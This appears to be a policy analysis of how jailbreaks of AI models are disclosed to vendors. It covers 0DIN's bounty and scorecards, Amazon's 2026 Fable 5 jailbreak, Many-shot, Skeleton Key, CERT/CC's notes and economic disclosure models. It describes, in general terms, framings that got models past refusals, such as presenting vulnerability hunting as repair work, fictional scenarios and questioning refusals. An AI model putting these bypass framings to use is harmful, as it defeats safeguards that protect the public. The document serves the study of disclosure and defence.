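Hall credits Anthropic with real progress. He treats 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on June 12, 2026, which cut the test short. He expected the count to rise once access returned and 0DIN's researchers could try their own techniques. Hall attributes the suspension to a hacker's viral jailbreak, but Willison relays a different account.

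He does not say how many jailbreaks 0DIN tried, which makes the 11 hard to interpret. The number may have been 1,683, judging by 0DIN's scorecards for individual models. The *claude-fable-5* scorecard lists 5,049 automated attempts, which 0DIN calls probes, over three scans, and 33 of them succeeded. That averages 1,683 probes and 11 successes per scan. The scorecard for Opus 4.7, listed as *claude-opus-4-7*, gives a score of 7.7%, and 130 successes out of 1,683 is also 7.7%. The simplest explanation is that 0DIN ran the same 1,683 probes against each model, though two matches could be a coincidence.

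| Model | Known jailbreaks that worked | Share, if 0DIN ran 1,683 probes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 130 | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91 | 5.4% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 11 | 0.7% |

If this is right, the suspension may not have cut the automated test short. 0DIN would have finished at least one complete run on Fable 5 but lost time for people to adapt old techniques or invent new ones. The scorecard has no dates, so 0DIN may have done some of the three scans after Anthropic restored access. In that case, the old jailbreaks did no better after the suspension than before it.

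The 11 successes may also represent fewer than 11 separate techniques. In June, 0DIN had about half as many reports as probes, so some probes are probably variations on the same jailbreak, and others may not come from bounty reports.

The scores also vary considerably for a single model. For Opus 4.7, 0DIN gives an average success rate of 11.26% alongside the score of 7.7%, and total successes divided by total probes is 6.1%. The fall from 130 to 91 is only 2.3 percentage points, less than the spread among these three figures, so it may not mean much. The fall from 91 to 11 is more convincing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes an independent test whose results are consistent with this. Researchers combined known attacks automatically and ran several hundred thousand prompts against a range of models. Fable 5 held up, and the cost of finding a universal jailbreak differed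 more than a hundredfold between models.

Another reason for caution about the trend is that 0DIN's catalog consists of jailbreaks that worked on earlier models, and Anthropic has had time to learn about many of them from 0DIN, the public list or its own bounty. A low count shows that Anthropic has closed known holes, but it is weaker evidence of how many unknown ones remain.

Other companies' models did much worse on the same kind of test. 0DIN's *Comprehensive security rankings* cover 26 models, and these had the highest success rates:

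| Model | Successful probes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 492 of 1,385 | 36% |
| Grok 4.20 | 465 of 1,385 | 34% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 309 of 1,683 | 18% |
| GPT-5 mini | 278 of 1,598 | 17% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 187 of 1,385 | 14% |

The sets of probes differ in size, which makes close comparisons unreliable, and 0DIN profits from the impression that AI models are insecure. But the difference between 0.7% and 36% is too large for these factors to explain. The higher rate also helps explain why 0DIN keeps most of its reports hidden. If a third of its probes still succeed on a widely used OpenAI model, many of its jailbreaks still affect a mainstream model, and under its own rule it doesn't publish those.

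0DIN tells a vendor about a jailbreak after contracting with the finder, but its terms don't cover notifying that vendor again, or notifying another, when the jailbreak turns out to work on a later model. Hundreds of probes succeeded on GPT-5.4, and 0DIN knows which ones, but the rankings leave it unclear whether OpenAI was told about them. OpenAI may have received the relevant reports and decided the jailbreaks weren't worth fixing, or it may equally have received none of the reports.

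### Signs that vendors act on the reports

0DIN could settle such questions by naming, or even just counting, the vendors that have opted in, but none of its public pages seems to do so. As evidence, it offers only the general claim that vendors are using the reports to patch their systems, and Mozilla implied much the same about the six techniques it put into the free scanner.

The 92 published reports are indirect evidence, because under the current rule each publication about a model means that 0DIN considered the flaw mitigated. But the vendor may have retired the vulnerable model or improved its refusals in general without acting on the report, and 0DIN's test would give the same result. The drop in successful probes between Claude models may also have happened without anyone acting on the reports. To show that its notices help, 0DIN would have to compare jailbreaks whose vendors opted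 in with similar ones whose vendors did not, and see which stopped working sooner. It seems to have all the data for this.

0DIN has also published little about its customers. The feed requires secure logins and lets an organization control which of its staff can see what, but these measures don't establish who the customers are. 0DIN asks for a passport from the researchers it pays, but its description of the feed mentions no check on the people who buy the prompts. Prospective subscribers have to write to Mozilla for details, so somebody may vet them at that stage. The launch listing, Product Hunt's *0DIN.ai Threat Intel*, recommended the feed to "defensive and offensive operators alike". That phrase describes a wide market, but it is less alarming than it sounds. In the security business, offensive operators include consultants whom companies hire to attack their systems, and the accompanying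 message from 0DIN's side mentioned such tests.

### More people warned than under an NDA

A supporter of 0DIN would compare it with the bounties described earlier. If Ines sells her jailbreak to A, only A's staff learn about it. If she sells it to 0DIN, A and B should both get a notice, and so can the homework firm that built its product on B's model, if it subscribes. The firm could run the prompt against its own product and, if it works, add a filter the same afternoon without waiting for B. No lab's bounty offers anything to a downstream vendor. Even on the free plan, the firm could probably see that somebody had found a jailbreak affecting B's model.

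The case for the feed is strongest for ordinary jailbreaks. Each one does little harm, and attackers have plenty of others, as the figures for GPT-5.4 suggest. A leak from the feed would add little to what a determined person could find on a forum. Defenders get a tested and organized collection that is hard for a small firm to assemble.

The benefit depends on how many defenders subscribe, and 0DIN does not publish that number. The firms that can afford a subscription probably already have security staff. A six-person homework start-up probably doesn't read a threat feed, in which case its users are no safer than they would have been under A's NDA.

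### The incentive to keep reports hidden

A less favorable view is that 0DIN has a commercial reason to delay publication. Its subscribers pay for reports that other people can't see, and publishing a report ends that exclusivity. For jailbreaks, 0DIN alone decides when to publish, by a standard it has not defined. Outsiders can't check whether it has applied the standard, because they don't know what the hidden reports contain. 0DIN advertises hundreds of days of early access, and a quick fix by the vendor followed by prompt publication would shorten that period and make the product worse.

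The incentive to withhold reports is probably weaker than it looks, because subscribers mainly want to know about new attacks. A two-year-old jailbreak that no longer works on any major model is worth very little to them, so 0DIN loses almost nothing by publishing it and gains some publicity. The incentive matters most for borderline reports, such as a jailbreak that still works on one aging model or succeeds one time in 20. In those cases, 0DIN could interpret "materially" and "mainstream" a little broadly and withhold more reports without anyone being dishonest.

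The 795 hidden reports fit both views. 0DIN may be protecting its product, or it may be withholding the reports out of caution because the jailbreaks still work on GPT-5.4 and Grok. 0DIN already tests its catalog on new models, so it could help outsiders tell the difference with little extra work. For each hidden report, it could publish the date the jailbreak last worked and the number of vendors affected, without describing the technique. If a large share had not worked on any model for six months, it would look as though 0DIN was protecting its product.

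Buyers could also misuse the jailbreaks they receive, and how much that matters depends on the jailbreak. It hardly matters who subscribes if a prompt gets a chatbot to recite song lyrics, but even a few hundred subscribers would be far too many for a universal jailbreak that produces detailed help with a biological weapon. In that case A's NDA would be safer, even though B would not learn of the jailbreak. 0DIN is unlikely to receive such a report at the prices it pays. If it did, it might well withhold the report from the feed, since it already chooses carefully which prompts go into its public dataset, but its published terms would not require it to.

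## Cases in which one jailbreak concerned several vendors

Most of 0DIN's public summaries don't name the models a jailbreak affected, so outsiders usually can't trace a report from its finder to each vendor. They can partly trace a few other jailbreaks because a company, a coordinator or the press described what happened. The most consequential case involved Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026. Amazon researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, the US government imposed export controls, and Anthropic withdrew the model from all customers for almost three weeks. Anthropic maintained that other companies' models could do the same things without a jailbreak.

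### Amazon's report on Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive work. According to Anthropic, the two share one underlying model, which finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. In the worst case, a jailbreak of Fable 5 could give anyone the abilities of Mythos 5.

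Amazon was an unusual finder. It had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic (Herrera and Nolan, 2026, *The week that changed AI*) and was among the first companies to receive an earlier Mythos model in April. It is also a peer vendor, since it develops its own models.

Anthropic sent the Amazon report to Katie Moussouris, the founder of the security firm Luta Security, and asked for her opinion. She gives the fullest public account of the report in the firm's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers took open-source code with known flaws and new code with planted ones, and asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus to look for security problems. Fable 5 refused. The researchers then presented the task as ordinary repair work, and after several manual steps they had scripts that tested whether the repairs worked.

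In Anthropic's slightly different account, Fable 5 identified a number of flaws and in one case produced code showing how to exploit one. Both accounts may refer to the same kind of script, since an obvious way to test a repair is to try the attack again. Much of the later disagreement comes from this overlap between defense and attack.

### Whom Amazon told, and when

Herrera and Nolan write that Amazon "promptly notified Anthropic", but don't say when or how. In their account, Amazon did so before it spoke to the government on June 11, so Anthropic had at most about two days of private warning. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) describes Amazon's calls to officials but no earlier notice to Anthropic. Anthropic has acknowledged reviewing the report but hasn't explained how it obtained a copy.

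On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, was on a call with White House officials about another matter. According to Herrera and Nolan, he mentioned the jailbreak, the officials urged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so that day. Jassy also told Bessent that he was concerned about the cyber abilities of all the leading models, including those from other labs. There is no sign that Amazon raised this wider concern with those labs.

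Parts of this account rest on unnamed sources. Amazon would not confirm its talks with officials, according to Reuters' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US crackdown, source says* (2026), and it did not confirm to the Washington Examiner that it had tested the models. It is also unclear who wanted the tests. One of Politico's sources claimed that the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model, according to Nolan's *A warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down Anthropic’s Mythos model* (2026). Axios reports that at least five other companies also called officials that evening and the next morning, but does not name them.

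Participants in Anthropic's paid program would have needed the company's consent to tell officials, but Amazon does not appear to have been under any such restriction. The result gives people who worry about NDAs little support for the view that finders should be free to talk.

### From a phone call to a worldwide shutdown

Anthropic and the government disagree about what happened the next day, Friday, June 12. An official told Axios that the administration had spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source told Axios that the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026) reports that David Sacks, a White House adviser, wrote publicly that the administration had asked Anthropic's chief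 executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused.

Both versions may be partly true. Anthropic officials argued to the administration that the jailbreak was simple and revealed no flaw in Fable 5's safety systems. A government official could easily have heard this as a refusal. The government gave Anthropic 90 minutes, compared with the 90 days that Google Project Zero gives software vendors.

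The directive arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic. It barred all foreign nationals, including those in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it cut off everyone, and by about 10 p.m. both models were offline.

The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 came back the next day with the new classifier against Amazon's technique. Anthropic built the classifier with the government's help and reports that CAISI researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both extraordinarily strong.

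Moussouris had argued that nobody could fix the behavior without making the model worse for defenders. Anthropic has conceded part of this, since the classifier now blocks more harmless coding requests. After the model returned, Moussouris complained of "trigger-happy guardrails" that stop defenders.

### Whether other models could do the same

On the day of the directive, Anthropic claimed that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws without a bypass. On June 30, it listed Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, among the less capable models that had found the flaws. It also asked eight models, five of its own and three from OpenAI and Moonshot AI, to demonstrate the single exploit, and all eight could.

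Anthropic ran these tests itself during a dispute and had a great deal to gain from the result, so we should want independent confirmation. Dozens of security experts seemed to provide it in an open letter on June 15. According to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*, they wrote that people could reproduce the findings with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus, Claude Sonnet and Kimi, and that AI had been finding bugs and writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year.

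The letter is weaker confirmation than it looks. In an account Luta Security published around the same time, Moussouris wrote that she appeared to be the only outside expert who had read the Amazon paper and that her colleagues had not yet seen it. They could vouch for what models generally do when asked to find bugs, but they could not have checked whether GPT-5.5 finds the particular flaws in Amazon's test.

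Moussouris had read the paper, and her opinion is probably the best independent evidence. She considered the behavior ordinary defensive work, not a bypass. She told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying her (quoted in Willison, 2026), and she designed Microsoft's first program for coordinating flaws that affect several vendors. But Anthropic chose her, and she doesn't claim to have rerun the tests on other companies' models. The flaws in the test were either already public or planted by the researchers, which makes it more plausible that weaker models could find them.

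The administration did not really dispute Anthropic's claim. An official told Axios that the administration saw no threat in other models because they had not reached Mythos's level. It was concerned about what a jailbreak of Fable 5 might eventually unlock, while Anthropic was arguing about what this one had unlocked. Sacks asked how a bypass that let people operate a cyberweapon could not be serious.

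The administration's concern has some basis, because a minor jailbreak can be a starting point for a universal one, as earlier government tests of Claude showed. But Anthropic found that Amazon's technique exposed no ability unique to Mythos, and said that no tester had found a universal jailbreak of Fable 5 by the end of June. Based on the public evidence, Anthropic seems to have been right about this jailbreak, but it is harder to judge from outside whether the government was right to worry about the next one.

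### Was OpenAI an affected vendor?

If Anthropic's claim is correct, the Amazon jailbreak concerned several vendors only in an unusual sense, because GPT-5.5 would find flaws in code on request, without a jailbreak. OpenAI had apparently decided to allow this sort of work, or at least had not blocked it, so it would presumably have learned nothing new from a warning.

OpenAI still had an interest in the report. If the US government considers the output dangerous enough to justify withdrawing a product, every company whose model produces it has reason to hear about the decision. If the output is harmless, Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for no good reason. The government answered that the model behind the safeguards matters more than the output. The same report could therefore be urgent for Anthropic and trivial for OpenAI, a difference that a transfer rate does not measure.

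Anthropic's two posts don't mention any private notice to OpenAI or Moonshot. OpenAI could have learned of the matter from Anthropic's public statement on June 12, if nobody had told it sooner. Moonshot could have read about Kimi in the experts' letter three days later. In its June 30 post, Anthropic promised to notify "appropriate government counterparts" of significant jailbreaks, but did not promise to notify other developers. It also started work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common scale for rating severity.

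### A second jailbreak, and a suspected third party

Most of the evidence suggests that the Amazon report led to the suspension, rather than the viral jailbreak that 0DIN's Hall blamed. A hacker known as Pliny the Liberator had published that jailbreak days earlier. Anthropic's June 30 account attributes the directive to the Amazon report, and Sacks wrote that the jailbreak came from a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government, which does not sound like Pliny.

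Pliny may still have contributed. CyberScoop reports that both Amazon's findings and another researcher's claim to have jailbroken Fable 5 had alarmed the administration. Hall's version would make this a different kind of case, in which the finder told everyone at once and no vendor, including Anthropic, got advance notice. Neither 0DIN nor Anthropic has reported whether Pliny's prompt worked on other companies' models.

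According to Nolan, Semafor's unnamed sources said the government suspected that a China-linked group had already used the jailbreak Amazon found. If so, an attacker had the technique within about three days of the model's release, which would bear directly on rediscovery. But Semafor could not establish the basis for the suspicion. Tom's Hardware describes the same story as a suspicion that the group had gained access to Mythos, which is a separate matter. Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access in its talks about the jailbreak. I would put little weight on this claim until there is evidence for it.

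### Two companies that told their rivals in 2024

Two older cases come closer to what company B would want. In each, a developer found a jailbreak that also worked on its competitors' models and said it had warned them. The models involved are long out of date.

In April 2024, Anthropic published *Many-shot jailbreaking*, a paper on a technique that fills a very long prompt with examples. The technique worked on Anthropic's Claude and on models from OpenAI and other companies. Anthropic wrote that it had confidentially briefed other developers in advance and that it hoped to encourage a culture in which developers share such exploits openly. It had already put some defenses in place. In one test, screening and altering prompts before they reached the model cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2%.

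On June 26 of that year, Microsoft described a jailbreak it called Skeleton Key, which gets a model to relax its own rules. Microsoft had tried it in April and May on models from Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic and Cohere, and it worked on nearly all of them. Microsoft told the other developers before publishing and added a filter to the models it hosts on Azure, its cloud service. Because the tests began in April at the earliest, the other developers had less than three months' notice, and possibly only a few weeks.

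In both cases we depend on the finder's account. Neither company published the dates of its warnings or the replies, so we don't know whether a rival changed anything as a result. The same is true of the warnings that Zou and colleagues gave four companies in 2023.

These companies had clear reasons to share their findings. Each had found the jailbreak through its own research, so no contract prevented disclosure, and publishing the work brought credit. A finder that plans to publish anyway also gives up little by warning others first. Anthropic's stated hope for a culture of sharing among developers is hard to reconcile with the terms it later wrote for its bounty. Control may explain this better than a change of heart, since Anthropic chose when to tell its rivals in 2024 and would keep that choice under the bounty's terms.

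### CERT/CC's note on eight AI services

*Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), a vulnerability note from the coordination center CERT/CC, describes the case with the best-documented dates. It covers two techniques, found by David Kuszmar (whose name the note misspells) and Jacob Liddle. One relies on a fictional scenario and the other on asking the model about its own refusals. Both worked on ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Mistral's service, and the first also worked on Meta AI. The prompts needed almost no changes from one service to another.

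When a finder sends CERT/CC a report, it contacts each vendor it believes to be affected, collects their statements on an online platform called VINCE, and publishes a note whether or not everyone has replied. Its usual deadline is 45 days after it first contacts a vendor. CERT/CC doesn't buy or sell reports, and the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sponsors the work. The note describes the jailbreaks only in general terms, so readers learn which services were vulnerable without receiving a prompt.

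CERT/CC gives the date on which it notified each company:

| Vendor | Notified | Days before publication on April 25, 2025 | Reply shown in the note |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Google, Mistral, OpenAI | March 6 | 50 | None |
| DeepSeek | March 6 | 50 | Statement dated March 27 |
| Meta | March 18 | 38 | None |
| X (Grok) | April 8 | 17 | None |
| Microsoft (Copilot) | No entry | – | – |

X was notified 33 days after the first group, and CERT/CC does not explain the delay. It may have taken time to find a contact, or someone may have tested Grok later than the others. The note has no entry for Microsoft, even though Copilot is on both lists of affected services. Microsoft built Copilot largely on OpenAI's models, so it is partly a downstream vendor, and coordinators tend to miss those. Microsoft may also have heard through another channel that the note doesn't record.

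It is harder to tell what the vendors fixed. CERT/CC writes that various vendors provided statements and changed their services to prevent the jailbreaks, but the note includes only a statement from DeepSeek, which took three weeks to reply. DeepSeek thanked the finders, argued that this was a traditional jailbreak and not a flaw in the system's architecture, and promised to keep improving its protections. CERT/CC lists DeepSeek as not affected by the first jailbreak, although it also names DeepSeek among the affected services earlier in the note. It lists the status of the other six companies as "unknown".

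These entries probably reflect a form designed for ordinary software, where a vendor can answer yes or no. DeepSeek in effect said yes, but that it didn't consider the problem that sort of flaw, an answer the form has no place for. CERT/CC acknowledges in the machine-readable version of its note that it supports only two statuses, known to be affected and known not to be affected. CERT/CC called both jailbreaks low in severity on their own, but considered the risk higher because so many services shared the weakness.

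CERT/CC's earlier note, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (January 30, 2025), names only ChatGPT. Dave Kuszmar reported the vulnerability. Three months later, CERT/CC listed eight services in its note on another jailbreak, apparently from the same finder. Cullen, who wrote both notes, included in the earlier one a reply in which OpenAI thanked Kuszmar for disclosing his findings and said it was working to make its models more robust. The earlier technique may have worked only on ChatGPT, or perhaps nobody tried it elsewhere. The number of vendors named in a report depends partly on how many the finder or coordinator has the time and accounts to test.

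### The cases side by side

The table leaves a cell as "not published" where the accounts give no answer.

| Case | Finder | Who heard first | Other vendors concerned | When they heard | When the public heard | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack strings, 2023 | Zou and colleagues | Not published | OpenAI, Google, Meta, Anthropic | Before publication | 2023 | Not published |
| Many-shot, 2024 | Anthropic | Anthropic | OpenAI and others | Before publication, no dates | April 2024 | Anthropic added some defenses |
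| Skeleton Key, 2024 | Microsoft | Microsoft | Meta, Google, OpenAI, Mistral, Anthropic, Cohere | Before publication, no dates | June 26, 2024 | Microsoft added a filter on Azure |
| ChatGPT-4o, 2025 | Kuszmar | Not published | None named | – | January 30, 2025 | OpenAI promised continued work |
| Two jailbreaks, 2025 | Kuszmar and Liddle | Five vendors, on March 6 | Eight services in all | March 6 to April 8 | April 25, 2025 | Changes by some vendors, whom CERT/CC does not name |
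| Fable 5, Amazon's report | Amazon | Anthropic, apparently by June 11 | OpenAI and Moonshot, on Anthropic's account | No private notice on record | June 12, 2026 | Anthropic added a classifier |
| Fable 5, posted prompt | Pliny the Liberator | Everyone at once | Not published | – | June 2026 | Anthropic disputed that it was a jailbreak |

In the CERT/CC case, a third party warned seven competing AI companies about the same jailbreaks and published within 50 days. CERT/CC did not mention any leak of the techniques in the meantime. The case shows that warning several vendors about ordinary jailbreaks is feasible at a pace familiar to software companies. It is unclear whether the warnings helped, and nobody has published a before-and-after test of any of the eight services.

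The 2025 jailbreaks were also low in severity and got past refusal training. CERT/CC has not published a comparable case involving a universal jailbreak that defeats a safeguard classifier. Sharing such a jailbreak with as many companies, some of them in other countries, would spread a far more dangerous technique, so a coordinator might reasonably tell fewer of them.

### Reports that leave no case

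The list is short, but that is weak evidence that such cases are rare, because it includes only those that someone described in public. None of the finders in the table appears to have been under a lab's bounty NDA. Anthropic and Microsoft described their own research, Kuszmar and Liddle went to a coordinator that publishes reports, and Amazon's part became public through leaks to reporters.

The jailbreaks that Anthropic bought through its paid challenges are missing for that reason, as are any found in OpenAI's biology challenges. If a participant ever asked permission to warn another company, both the request and the answer would be confidential.

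Private warnings between labs can be just as invisible. We know that Anthropic briefed its competitors in 2024 only because Anthropic chose to mention it. Safety teams at rival companies may exchange such reports every month or almost never, so the few well-publicized cases could make the industry look either more secretive or more cooperative than it is. To find out which, we would need the number of jailbreak reports each company received and the number it passed on, and no lab publishes both.

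The Fable 5 affair could make future cases rarer. Ben Murphy, a fellow at the think tank Institute for Progress, warned that the directive might discourage AI labs from being open with the government, according to Nolan. The same worry applies to openness between companies, because a lab that tells a competitor about a jailbreak of its own model currently has to trust the competitor not to tell the Treasury.

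## Economic models of confidential and shared reports

Too few public cases exist to settle whether sharing a jailbreak report with rival vendors does less harm than keeping it confidential. Economists took up a similar question about software flaws in the early 2000s, when security firms began buying reports and selling subscribers early protection. Their theory fits jailbreaks only loosely, but it helps identify which facts matter, and researchers have measured some of those facts for software.

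### A paid intermediary and a public coordinator

*Market for Software Vulnerabilities?* (Kannan and Telang, 2005) compares a public coordinator like CERT/CC, which pays finders nothing and warns everyone for free, with a paid intermediary like the security firm iDefense, which pays finders and warns only its subscribers.

The model includes one software flaw, a finder, an attacker, a single intermediary and many users. The software's vendor plays no part. The finder and the attacker each have some chance of finding the flaw without trying, and can raise that chance by working harder. If the attacker finds it first, he attacks all the users. If the finder does, the users she warns can protect themselves.

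Suppose the finder has a chance f of finding the flaw during the product's life and the attacker has a chance h. When both find it, each is equally likely to have been first, so:

chance that the attacker is first = h × (1 − f/2)

chance that the finder is first = f × (1 − h/2)

chance that the finder is first and the attacker finds it later = f × h/2

If f is 0.4 and h is 0.3, these come to 0.24, 0.34 and 0.06. A subscription is useless in the first case because the attack comes before any warning. If the intermediary keeps the flaw secret, a subscription helps only in the last case, when the attacker later finds the flaw independently. But if the intermediary warns its subscribers and then leaks the flaw, the attacker gets it whenever the finder discovers it first. The subscription then helps with probability 0.34 instead of 0.06, which makes it nearly six times as valuable.

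The intermediary can charge more when there is a leak. Under Kannan and Telang's assumptions about how losses vary between users, its best fee is four-ninths of the largest loss any user could suffer, multiplied by the chance that the subscription prevents an attack. If the largest loss is $9,000, the fee is $240 without a leak and $1,360 with one. Either way, only the third of users with the most to lose subscribe.

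The table applies their formulas to these invented numbers. It assumes that without a reward the finder's chance drops to 0.1 and the attacker's rises to 0.35. The cost to users includes subscription fees.

| Arrangement | Finder's chance | Attacker's chance | Average cost to a user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public coordinator, no reward | 0.1 | 0.35 | $1,000 |
| Paid intermediary that leaks | 0.4 | 0.3 | $1,480 |
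| Paid intermediary that doesn't leak | 0.4 | 0.3 | $850 |
| Public coordinator that pays finders | 0.4 | 0.3 | $720, plus the rewards |

In Kannan and Telang's model, an unregulated intermediary leaks information about flaws, and users are almost always worse off than if nobody had paid for reports. An intermediary that doesn't leak, whether by rule or by choice, does better than a coordinator that pays nothing for reports when few people would report flaws for free. When many people would, the coordinator does better because it warns everyone, while the intermediary warns only its paying customers. The best arrangement in the model is a coordinator that pays finders with public money and warns everyone. Rewards also discourage attackers, who put less effort into looking for a flaw when they expect someone else to find it first.

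They offered no evidence that any intermediary had deliberately leaked a flaw. They noted only that doing so carried no legal liability at the time, and that many people in the industry believed firms scared customers to increase sales.

### How well the model fits jailbreaks

In the hypothetical case, company A resembles the intermediary that doesn't leak. It buys Ines's report and protects its own customers. Company B's customers are like non-subscribers, who are harmed only if an attacker finds the technique independently, but they can't buy protection from A without switching to its model. Mozilla's 0DIN is closer to the paid intermediary, but it also notifies vendors, and there is no sign that it leaks reports on purpose.

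Kannan and Telang's model fits jailbreaks worst in its treatment of who gets hurt. Its users weigh their own losses against the fee. The victim of a weapon built with a chatbot's help may never have used a chatbot, so no subscriber's willingness to pay reflects that harm. An intermediary could therefore serve its subscribers well and still do little for the people most at risk.

Their point about voluntary reports applies better to jailbreaks. People post ordinary jailbreaks online for free, so the theory gives little reason to pay for more of them. A universal jailbreak that also defeats a classifier can take 30 hours or more to find, and few people would do that for free. For these jailbreaks, the theory supports paying for reports and warning everyone who can use the warning.

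### Attacks after paid disclosure

Paid intermediaries look better in data on real attacks than in the theoretical models. In *Are Markets for Vulnerabilities Effective?*, Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2012) examined two years of alerts from security systems that watch networks for signs of known attacks. Flaws made public through a paid intermediary had a lower risk of exploitation and fewer attempted attacks, and the attacks spread less widely.

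Ransbotham, Mitra and Ramsey (2008) gave more detail in a conference paper with the same title as the 2012 article. They used more than 2.4 billion alerts from 2006 and 2007 and a sample of 13,249 flaws, 345 of which came through paid intermediaries. They found that the paid route delayed attacks and reduced their number but did not change the likelihood that someone would eventually exploit the flaw. The 2012 article also reports a lower risk. The two results may be compatible if "risk" in the article means the chance of an attack at any given moment, but I would rely more on the findings that both versions share.

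These results don't refute Kannan and Telang. The intermediaries in the data were mainly iDefense and the Zero Day Initiative (ZDI), and Ransbotham and colleagues describe the paid route as private disclosure to vendors, which is close to the case in which the intermediary doesn't leak. Ransbotham and colleagues also suggest that concern for reputation may discourage deliberate leaks.

Part of the difference may come from the kinds of flaws in each group. Ransbotham and colleagues note that many flaws outside the paid route became known only because attackers were already using them, and such flaws would have attracted more attacks under any arrangement.

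The data also leave out the flaws that matter most for NDAs, because a flaw entered the sample only when somebody disclosed it. In 2006 and 2007, ZDI still kept each report secret until the vendor had a patch. If attackers independently found one of these hidden flaws, it presumably did not count as a market disclosure. The study therefore offers some evidence on how attacks develop after a paid report becomes public, but very little on reports that stay hidden.

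### How often two people find the same flaw

The danger of keeping a report confidential depends largely on how likely others are to find the same flaw. Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, studied 2,679 software flaws, nearly all of high or critical severity, and found that two or more independent parties had reported 12.7% of them. The rate was 10.8% for Chrome, 14.0% for Firefox, 21.9% for Android and 3.5% for OpenSSL, though the OpenSSL group had only 57 flaws.

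*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, a study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart at the research organization RAND, gave a much lower estimate the same year. They obtained 207 exploits, or working attacks on flaws, from a private group whose collection they treated as a stand-in for a government's. They divided 14 years into equal periods and calculated the share of the group's secret flaws that other people had found and made public by the end of each, removing those flaws before the next period. The median share was 5.7% for one-year periods and 0.87% for 90-day periods. Over the whole 14 years, the share was 40%.

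Herr and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in the data and in what each team counted. Flaws reported to a vendor may be of any type, whereas the RAND group collected flaws useful for attacks. The easier a flaw is to find, the more people are likely to find it. This fits the figures that the bounty company Bugcrowd gave Herr and colleagues, in which 16.9% of the most severe flaws were rediscovered, compared with 28.1% and 25.8% in the next two grades.

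The two teams also counted different events. Herr and colleagues counted any second report to the vendor, including one from the vendor's own automated testing system, while Ablon and Bogart counted only flaws that became public. The blogger hboeck objects that nobody can learn the true rate from RAND's data, because the data don't record when an attacker finds a flaw and keeps quiet. Ablon partly concedes the point, saying it would be ideal to compare several private collections.

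We need the chance that an attacker finds something a friendly researcher has already found, and neither rate measures it. Herr and colleagues probably miss some rediscoveries, because people stop reporting a flaw once the vendor has published a fix. But bug hunters also read one another's work and use similar tools, so their finds are not always independent, which may push the estimate too high.

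Neither 0DIN nor the labs seem to publish how often they receive duplicate jailbreak reports, so the software rates are a rough guide for now. An ordinary role-play jailbreak probably resembles Bugcrowd's less severe flaws, which researchers often find more than once. A universal jailbreak designed to defeat one classifier seems closer to the flaws in RAND's collection.

An attacker also doesn't need Ines's jailbreak if another works as well. Ablon makes a similar point about software, where flaws may stay secret for years because there are so many that two people seldom find the same one. When there are that many flaws, fixing one protects people only a little, and so does warning B if many other jailbreaks work on its model.

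### One jailbreak and two rivals

An example with invented numbers shows how these considerations combine. Ines has reported a jailbreak to company A, which has fixed it. Attackers will rediscover it within a year with probability 0.2. It works on company B's model with probability 0.6 and on company C's with probability 0.3. Both transfer rates are within the range researchers have measured.

If A tells nobody, the expected number of rivals that an attacker could exploit is:

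0.2 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.18

If A tells both rivals at once and they fix the problem within a month, only a rediscovery during that month can hurt them. Assuming that rediscovery is equally likely at any time of year, the expected number falls to:

0.2 ÷ 12 × (0.6 + 0.3) = 0.015

Telling rivals about the jailbreak may also cause it to leak. If telling them adds x to the chance of a leak before they have fixed it, this adds 0.9x to the expected number of exposed rivals. Sharing helps as long as 0.9x is less than 0.18 − 0.015 = 0.165, so x must be below about 0.18.

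The transfer rates don't affect this limit, because a leak and a rediscovery would expose the same rivals. They do affect whom A should tell, because warning B alone prevents twice as much exposure as warning C alone, although a leak from either company would endanger both. Telling B alone is worthwhile if it adds no more than about 0.12 to the chance of a leak, and telling C alone if it adds no more than about 0.06.

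The limit changes considerably with the other assumptions.

| Change to the example | Exposed rivals if A is silent | Exposed rivals if A tells both, without a leak | Added chance of a leak above which sharing does harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.18 |
| Attackers rediscover it at RAND's yearly rate of 5.7% | 0.05 | 0.004 | 0.05 |
| 60% of the year's rediscoveries come in the first month | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
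| Only B fixes it | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.12 |
| Neither fixes it | 0.18 | 0.18 | Any |
| A leak does five times as much harm as a rediscovery | 0.18 | 0.015 | 0.04 |

The 60% figure comes from Herr and colleagues, who found that more than 60% of rediscoveries of Chrome and Android vulnerabilities happened within a month of the first report. If jailbreaks follow the same pattern, most of the danger has passed by the time B and C have a fix, so A has to warn them within days to help much.

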